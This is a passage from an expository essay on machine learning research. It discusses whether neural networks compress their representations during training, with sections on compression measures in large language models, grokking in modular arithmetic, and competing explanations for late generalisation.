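Better estimates did not settle whether compression comes late in training. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, used estimators that adapt to the network's activity instead of a fixed scale. They found compression even without saturating activation functions, though the amount varied widely between random starting points. Penalising large weights increased compression, but only compression in the last layer correlated with generalisation. By contrast, *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reported no compression phase in convolutional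 networks, even with tanh.

A fall in binned information can still reflect a real change, because representations have moved closer together relative to the bin size, which may affect how the next layer treats them. But the fall describes only the distances between representations, and a different bin size can give a different result.

### Compression during the training of language models

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, looked for the two phases in large language models. Sorting every unit's output into bins would need far too much memory, so they used an estimate that needs less. For each token, they scale a layer's representation to length one, which leaves only its direction. They then divide the token among 100 randomly drawn reference directions, giving the closest ones the largest shares. They average these shares over all the tokens in a sample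 of text. The entropy of the averages is a single number that measures how widely the representations spread.

With only four reference directions, suppose the representations of all tokens together spread evenly over the four, which is an entropy of 2 bits, while those of any particular token spread over two, which is 1 bit. Knowing the token then removes 1 of the 2 bits, so the information about the input is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Conklin and colleagues call this the complexity of the representations. The same calculation with the following token gives what they call expressivity. They average both over all layers and call their ratio optimality:

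optimality = I(Y;Z) / I(X;Z)

At a ratio of 1, every bit that the model keeps about the current token is matched by a bit about the next one.

The main case was the series of checkpoints of OLMo2 7B. On 10,000 samples of web text, complexity and expressivity both rose at first. Then, around when the loss began to level off, complexity fell slowly while expressivity held steady, and this continued for most of the training. The 32-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. The pattern also appeared with two other kinds of text, and with 50 reference directions instead of 100.

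Other models did not follow this pattern. OLMo2 1B went through the first phase but then oscillated and moved slowly away from a ratio of 1. Pythia 6.9B was still expanding its representations late in training, while the smaller Pythia 1.4B compressed. Conklin and colleagues suggest that OLMo2 1B was too small for its 4 trillion tokens of data, and that Pythia 6.9B, which saw about 300 billion, had not trained for long enough. Both explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the results were known. Training models of one size on different amounts of text would test them directly.

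They also compared these measures in finished models with the models' scores on six benchmarks. Across 47 models from six families, optimality had a rank correlation of 0.52 with average performance. Complexity alone had a correlation of −0.38, and expressivity alone had almost none. Optimality did not predict how well models follow precise instructions (0.07). The strongest correlation, 0.76, was with how well the representations separated answers that people preferred from answers they rejected.

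These are differences between finished models, which also differ in data, size and training methods, and models from one family are not independent cases. They do not show that a model improves because it compresses. In *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, an essay on the same work, Conklin argues that compression does cause improvement, because discarding detail places inputs with similar roles close together, so that a new input lands near familiar ones for which the model already has sensible outputs. *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* describes a training method that alternates between memorising and compressing. When used to train GPT-2, an early language model, the method halved an entropy measure of the representations and improved the loss by 4.8%. But the method changes the whole course of training, so the improvement may not come from the compression.

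Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers only estimate the entropy of a model's representations and are meant for comparing models on the same text. The method ignores the length of each representation. It also cannot handle contexts of more than four tokens, because longer sequences are too rare in the sample.

Rare sequences also make the ratio harder to interpret. It came closer to 1 when they measured information about sequences of two to four tokens, which they interpret as better compression of context. But if every sequence in the sample occurred only once, complexity and expressivity would be equal by construction, and the ratio would be 1 even for an untrained model. For single tokens, the limit is also less strict than it looks. Expressivity could in principle exceed complexity, because a layer can contain information about the next token that comes from earlier words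 and not from the current one.

The loss kept falling during the second phase, though more slowly. This is the most relevant detail for the argument about sequential learning, because the model was still learning to predict text while its representations kept less information about the current token. In models with better benchmark scores, the representations held proportionally less information about the current token and more about the tokens just before it. Part of the apparent compression may therefore be information about context replacing information about single words.

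### Grokking

The clearest case of late generalisation is grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues described in 2022. Their networks, which were much smaller than these language models, fitted their training data quickly but for a long time predicted new examples no better than chance. Their accuracy on new examples then rose to nearly perfect.

The usual task is modular arithmetic. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) used addition modulo 113, so 100 + 20 = 7. They trained a small transformer on 20% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, about 2,550, and tested it on the rest. Each number is a separate symbol to the network, so nothing in the input shows that 20 comes after 19. The network can fit the training set by storing every answer, but it can answer the remaining questions only if it finds some structure in the sums.

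The network can keep changing during the long wait, even though training accuracy stays at 100%. Accuracy measures only whether the correct answer is the most probable one. A network that gives every correct answer a probability of 95% has perfect accuracy, but its loss is still 0.07 bits per answer, and raising the probability to 99% would cut that to 0.01. Most experiments also use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each update and so keeps changing the network even when the loss is close to zero.

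### The rise and fall of complexity

DeMoss and colleagues measured how far they could compress the network itself at each stage of training. They reduced the rank of the weight matrices, rounded the numbers and compressed the result with bzip2, a standard program for shrinking files. They then searched for the smallest file that kept the network's training loss within a set distance of the original. Unlike the requential code length, this compressed size can fall during training.

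The networks' complexity rose while they memorised the training set, peaked at about the time they had fitted it, and fell as they generalised. This happened for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Without regularisation, complexity generally stayed high and the networks never generalised.

The pattern is visible only with a good enough compressor. Compressing the raw parameters with bzip2 gave an almost flat curve, because noise from random initialization and training dominates the file. Rounding alone missed the rise and fall in the addition and subtraction networks trained with weight decay. The full method produced files 30 to 40 times smaller than the naive method did, but it allows a fairly large drop in quality. In the main experiments the loss could change by 1, which for a network with almost no loss lets the average probability of the correct answer fall to about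 37%. Stricter and looser limits gave the same pattern.

Even the simplest networks remained too complex for an Occam bound to guarantee anything. By the formula given earlier, a network trained on 2,550 examples gets a guarantee only if its description is shorter than about 7,400 bits, which is under one kilobyte. The measurements therefore show that the network became simpler, but not that it was a short description of its data.

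Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, measured a network's complexity by estimating how many separate linear rules it uses, rather than by file size. For each pair of inputs, they move in a straight line from one to the other and check whether the output also moves in a straight line. If it does, one linear rule covers both inputs. They combine the results for all pairs into an estimate called the linear mapping number. If the inputs form three equal groups, each with its own rule and no linear link between groups, the number is 3.

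For addition modulo 31, the network had memorised its training set by update 200 and generalised by about update 7,600. Between those points, the linear mapping number of the first hidden layer fell steadily, roughly in line with the loss on new examples, so the network was still changing while its training accuracy was constant. In the other layers, the measure levelled off soon after memorisation.

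In another task, the network had to compare two five-digit binary numbers and report which digits differ. After the network had generalised, the linear mapping number rose from about 15 to about 20, then fell again. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network switched between two correct solutions. One treats the pairs (0,1) and (1,0) alike and needs three rules for each of the five digits, or 15 in total. The other treats them separately and needs four rules per digit, or 20 in total. If so, a network can become more complex without generalising worse.

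### Rival explanations

One explanation is that a general solution grows slowly from the start through constructive updates, because every example reinforces it. This raises the question of why memorisation comes first. *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, by Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob, suggests that memorising one example requires getting only about one parameter right, whereas a general circuit has many parts that must work together.

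A shared circuit can learn more slowly at first than weights that each serve a single example, even if many examples use the circuit. Suppose a network can fit 100 examples either with a private weight for each or with one shared circuit whose output is the product of four weights that start at 0.1. The gradient for one shared weight is the product of the other three, 0.001, and it is the same for all 100 examples, so the average is also 0.001. The gradient for a private weight is 1 on its own example and 0 on the rest, so the average is 0.01, ten times as large. The shared weights get the larger gradient only after they grow past about 0.22. By then the private weights may have removed most of the error, leaving little gradient to strengthen the shared circuit, which could explain the long delay.

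In a second explanation, regularisation is the main cause. To produce an output of 1 for each of 100 examples, a network can give each example its own weight of 1 or use a single shared weight of 1. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 100 in the first case and 1 in the second. A network that starts by memorising can therefore reduce the penalty and still fit the data by shifting to the shared weight. On this account, weight decay removes the memorisation, as results from the networks of DeMoss and colleagues suggest.

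But regularisation is not always necessary. Kaarel and Dmitry cite published cases in which networks trained without it generalised long after memorising the training data. Vaintrob adds that small initial weights can have a similar effect to regularisation, because the closest solutions then have small weights too. Some of the architectures he and Panickssery tried generalised better without weight decay. Their results are compatible with those of DeMoss and colleagues if the need for regularisation depends on the architecture and the initial weights. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) cites work by Mallinar and colleagues on grokking modular arithmetic in models that are not neural networks, which suggests that the details of one architecture cannot fully explain grokking.

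On a third account, the network combines many narrow circuits into fewer, broader ones. Two circuits that each store one answer merge into one that handles both, then larger circuits merge, until one covers the whole task. A circuit that approximates the correct rule for part of the number range would be a useful intermediate step. The steady fall in the linear mapping number fits this account, but it fits gradual replacement equally well, where the network weakens a memorising solution and strengthens a general one without combining any circuits. Telling the two accounts apart would require identifying the circuits and following them through training.

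### Raising the learning rate 100-fold

A proposed test is to raise the learning rate 100-fold once test accuracy starts to improve. If the network has already found the general circuit, and training is slow only because memorisation has made the gradients tiny, grokking should finish about 100 times faster. If the network still has to combine circuits one after another, the speed-up should be much smaller.

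Several people have informally tried raising the learning rate during grokking, with conflicting results. In one network that learned modular addition, a 100-fold increase ruined accuracy, but a tenfold increase shortened the rest of grokking from about 1,700 updates to 150. In a different set of runs, accuracy collapsed after every increase, though it recovered fully after a 50-fold increase but not after a tenfold one. On a task with permutations, no increase helped. On modular division, a learning rate five times higher worked very well when used from the first update, but switching to it during grokking destroyed the progress already made.

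The test would be hard to interpret even if the results agreed. These experiments generally use Adam or AdamW, which rescale gradients, so small gradients do not necessarily produce small updates. In AdamW the learning rate also scales the weight decay. With the settings of DeMoss and colleagues, each update shrinks the weights by 0.1%, so a weight no longer needed to fit the data would take about 4,600 updates to fall to 1% of its size. A learning rate 100 times higher would shrink it by 10% per update, so faster grokking would be equally good evidence that weight decay removes memorisation. Switching off weight decay once the network has memorised its data, without changing the learning rate, would separate the explanations better.

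### Grokking and the four premises

Grokking gives little support to the idea that small updates lead networks to general solutions. In Vaintrob and Panickssery's experiments, networks generalised better with fairly high learning rates. Lowering the rate and training for longer to compensate made them more likely to stay with a memorising solution. Vaintrob's preferred explanation is that large, noisy steps push a network out of narrow solutions, where a step that helps with one example easily makes the network worse on another, but not out of broad ones. He does not know whether small steps would eventually reach the general solution too. The result counts against very small steps but not against gradual learning, because an update that is large by this standard can still change only a small part of what the network computes.

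The general solution does not seem to build on the memorised answers, although the order of events looks sequential, with memorisation before generalisation. In most of the architectures that Vaintrob and Panickssery studied, test accuracy rose sharply long before the network had fitted even half of its training set. The general circuit may also be growing during the plateau, like the hidden progress in networks that learn sparse parities. Within the general solution, the circuits for modular addition often form in groups, so the order there is no clearer.

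The number of examples that reinforce a regularity does not by itself determine whether a network learns it first. All the sums in the training set follow one rule, yet the network can memorize them separately before it learns that rule. At the start, the network's representations of two sums may have little in common, so their gradients need not agree. In the calculation with four shared weights, every example pushes the same way along the shared direction, but only weakly. These results are consistent with the premise that related updates add up, but the prediction that shared regularities come first holds only if they are not much harder to learn than the separate examples are to memorize.

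The evidence is stronger for a link between compression and generalisation, because two measures of complexity fell as networks began to generalise. It is less clear which causes which. Regularisation makes networks simpler and makes them generalise, so the two would change together even if neither caused the other. DeMoss and colleagues came closer to intervening on complexity when they penalised the effective rank of the weight matrices. The networks trained with this penalty grokked and were the most compressible of those compared. However, those runs also used weight decay and noise in the weights, so one can't attribute the improvement to lower rank alone.
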